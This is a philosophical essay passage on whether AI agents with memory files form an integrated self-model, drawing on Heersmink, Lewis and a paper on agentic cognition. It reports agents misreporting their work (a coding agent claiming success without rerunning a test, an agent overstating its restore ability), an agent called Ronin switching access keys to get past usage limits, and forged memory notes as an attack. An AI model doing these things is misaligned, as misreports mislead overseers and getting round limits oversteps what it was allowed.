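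Heersmink answers several critics who deny that a person can extend, though some of them accept that a mind can. Lynne Rudder Baker objects that a person made of changing biological and artificial parts wouldn't last over time. Heersmink replies that diaries and photographs often change less than people do. Eric Olson thinks that we are human animals, so a notebook can't be part of us. Tom Buller ties being a person to conscious experience, which takes place in the body. In *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, Harris (2020) examines several accounts of what makes someone the same person over time and finds that none supports an extended self.

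Most of these objections don't apply to an AI agent. It has no animal body for the files to be outside of, and Heersmink's reply to Baker becomes more plausible, since an owner can change the model overnight and keep the files. That doesn't make the agent a person, but the retailer doesn't need it to be one, because it cares only whether the agent's information about itself works as a whole.

For this question, the most useful idea in Heersmink's paper is an analogy from the philosopher Marya Schechtman. An archive contains all the facts about somebody's life, while a biography connects them by picking out what was important and what led to what. Schechtman thinks a person emerges only from the biography. An agent's memory folder is usually much closer to an archive.

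### Location and integration are separate questions

An archive or a biography can be stored on paper or in a brain. Whether a fact is stored internally or externally is therefore weak evidence of whether it is connected with anything else. Perry's belief that a shopper was making a mess was in his head from the beginning, but it didn't affect the decision it should have.

| | Fragments | Integrated |
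|---|---|---|
| In the weights | A model trained to predict one of its habits is no better at predicting the others | A model whose estimate of its own skill changes whenever the skill does |
| In files | A note tells the agent to restore failed copies after the restore command has gone | A ledger in which removing a command also flags every plan that relies on it |

The first example of a fragment shows that moving a self-description into the weights doesn't guarantee that its parts will fit together. Proving that a memory file belongs to the agent also shows only that the agent has a fragment.

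Integration requires the parts of a model with files to be consistent, change together and inform every relevant decision. The withdrawn restore command lets us check whether they meet these requirements. On Wednesday, the administrator removes the command and the scaffold updates the tool list, but the memory file still contains Tuesday's line, "If a copy goes wrong, restore the table from backup." The agent now has two incompatible descriptions of what it can do.

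The withdrawal should also make the agent readier to ask a person for help, because a failed copy is now harder to undo and mistakes are therefore more serious. The $25 forecast for the invoices may be too low as well. Ordinary text files don't link these entries, so the agent or a program has to work out the consequences and edit each one. Finally, the correction has to reach every decision it affects. If an OpenClaw agent hands the copying to a helper, the helper receives only two of the main agent's files, so it won't receive a correction written in any other file.

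*Agentic Cognitive Depth* describes a procedure that could provide this kind of integration. Let *W* be everything the agent has stored about its task, its tools and itself. At each step, it does the following:

1. It copies the relevant parts of *W* into a temporary working model, *m*.
2. It reasons from *m* and acts.
3. It compares the result with *m* and revises *m* if the two disagree.
4. It writes the revised version back to *W*.

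Revising means withdrawing old conclusions as well as adding new ones, an idea from a 1985 theory of rational belief change by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Contradictions build up if an agent doesn't revise, and it loses what it has learned if it doesn't write the changes back to its files. According to the proposal, current agents often fail at revision because they reword a tool result that contradicts their earlier assumptions until it seems to agree with them.

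It illustrates the danger with an invented coding agent. The agent corrects a faulty comparison in a program to make a test pass, but the same test then fails in a different way. While fixing that, the agent overwrites part of its earlier edit and brings back the original fault. It then reports success without rerunning the test. Each step might seem reasonable to someone who looked at it separately.

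The context window can stand in for *m*. All the text in a prompt can influence the model's output, so a capable model might detect that the restore command has gone, work out what follows for the invoices and decide well. For that decision, the model and its files would function as an integrated self-model. But if nobody corrects the old line in the memory file, the model has to detect the same conflict again in Thursday's session. An agent can therefore be fairly well integrated in one session and much less so in the next.

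### Does the whole system have the self-model?

One answer is that the model, scaffold and files together have a self-model that no part has alone. Lewis, who gives the most detailed account of agents in these terms, compares an agent to what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls a strange loop, in which a system's picture of the world comes to include the system itself and then guides what the system does. This loop is hidden in people, but an OpenClaw agent reads its identity files, acts, and can edit the files it will read next time, so anyone with access to the files can inspect much of the loop.

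Lewis calls a system autoreflective if it can recognise that it is in an environment that acts on it, describe some of its own design or limits, draw conclusions about its own state from those descriptions, and build the results back into how it works. A character bot that Lewis made in 2024 didn't meet this definition. It claimed to be destroying cities with malicious code, and when Lewis pointed out that it couldn't write even the simplest program, it didn't treat this as evidence about itself.

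The main evidence is about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days. People could pose as agents there, so Lewis looked for timing that no human typist could manage. An agent called void_watcher, for instance, posted three different replies in about a second, all to comments made minutes earlier. This is good evidence that software wrote the replies, but the timing can't show what an owner had told the agent to do.

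Lewis also argues that what the agents wrote about their situation on Moltbook must have come from their prompts and files, because the site was brand new and no major model had been retrained since it opened. Much of the general talk about memory and identity probably still came from the weights.

Evidence for the last of the four abilities is weaker. An agent called Ronin complained that limits on its access to a model were stopping it from working, and reported building a system that switched to another access key when it reached a limit. Lewis counts this as building a conclusion about itself into its operation. But the source is Ronin's own post, and agents have reported successes that never happened. Lewis also cites void_watcher's promise to improve an invented language after other agents criticized it, but the improved version never appeared.

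Ronin also suggested a way out of the circle about Monday and Tuesday. In one post, it located the self in the moment when an agent agrees with a decision made by a process that no longer exists. On this account, later agreement connects the sessions. But an agent could agree with a forged note just as easily, so the account would let an attacker write part of the agent's past.

Lewis finds no cohesive self in an agent, whose personality file may be on its owner's computer while its weights run in rented data centres. The four abilities don't require integration either, since an agent could show all of them while its tool list and memory file contradict each other. So *Autoreflection* supports the claim that a whole system can represent itself, but leaves open whether the parts of that representation fit together.

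### Or does the model have to supply the integration?

Someone who agrees with Rupert could say that the same agent's files are data, and that any integration happens when the model reads them. Text can't check itself, so an outdated line about backups stays in the files until something works out that it is no longer true. In the experiments on seeking help, models often chose wrongly even when they had all the relevant numbers, which shows that a model can be given facts together without combining them.

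The claim that text is only data is more convincing for a single decision than for a week's work. Whatever the model works out on Wednesday is gone by Thursday unless somebody writes it down, and the model can't reconcile a note that never reaches its context window. A better model can help with these problems by writing better notes and searching for them more carefully, but then part of the order it creates is in the files.

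### Or can a controller manage without one?

The remaining possibility is that nothing needs an integrated self-model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* argues that today's agents lack a layer above the working loop. This layer would have a monitor that watches the whole run and a controller that steps in when something goes wrong. Agents that reflect on their mistakes come close to having this layer, but they usually correct one answer and don't change the rest of the run. Some existing systems have part of it. VeriPlan connects a language model that writes plans to a program that checks them against formal rules. The router that passed on tasks in a model's weak areas did something similar with a table of scores.

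The retailer could build its controls from simple parts of this kind. One rule would stop the agent at $400, a second would lock the invoices until a certain date, and a third would block risky copies when no restore command was available. Each rule depends on only one or two facts, not on a picture of the agent as a whole.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* itself goes further than this, recommending that developers write down what is now scattered across prompts, weights, stored data and controller code. Its seven components include a self-model in the form of a capability registry, and separate models of the tools, the task, and other agents and users. The agent's track record with accented names would go in the registry, but the missing restore command belongs with the tools, and the promise to the accountant belongs with the task or with other people. The decision about the invoices would draw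 on at least three of the seven components, and writing each one down separately wouldn't connect them.

If the controller connects the information about the agent, so that removing a tool updates both the plans and the estimated harm from errors, it contains something very like an integrated self-model. The agent would have that self-model only if we count the controller as part of it, so the disagreement with the whole-system view would be mostly about words. The controller view differs in substance from the whole-system view only if separate rules are enough without being connected.

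### What would tell the three views apart?

None of the philosophical arguments can settle this, but the three views lead to different predictions. The retailer could test those predictions by giving several versions of its agent the same facts and a series of decisions that each depend on more than one of those facts.

| View | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
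| The whole system has the self-model | Linking the entries in the files improves decisions, even with the same model and the same facts | Linked and unlinked files work equally well |
| The model supplies the integration | With every fact in the context window, better models decide better and the arrangement of the notes hardly matters | A weaker model with linked files matches a stronger one with loose notes |
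| Separate controls are enough | The agent acts correctly even when its own account of itself is wrong | Errors gather in decisions that no rule anticipated |

Better models and better files would probably both help, so one comparison wouldn't settle the question. A more informative test would be whether linking the files helps less as models improve. If the benefit disappeared, even in jobs that last many sessions, the model would seem to be doing the integrating. If it persisted mainly in long jobs, that would suggest that no model can make up for notes that became inconsistent while it wasn't reading them.

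*Agentic Cognitive Depth* proposes a suitable test, in which researchers run the same task twice with one deliberate change and compare the results. In the retailer's case, an administrator could withdraw the restore command halfway through one of the runs. The researchers would then check whether the agent changed its plan for the invoices, asked for help sooner and told its helpers, or merely stopped using the command. The paper reports no such results yet. It predicts that agents with explicit, well-maintained models of their situation will do better on such tests, even when compared with agents that have the same overall success rate.

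The researchers should also ask the agent what it can do. Suppose a rule correctly blocks every risky copy, but the agent keeps telling the head of IT that it can restore any table. The tables are safe for now, but the head of IT might approve a riskier plan or cancel the separate backups, relying on an ability the agent no longer has.
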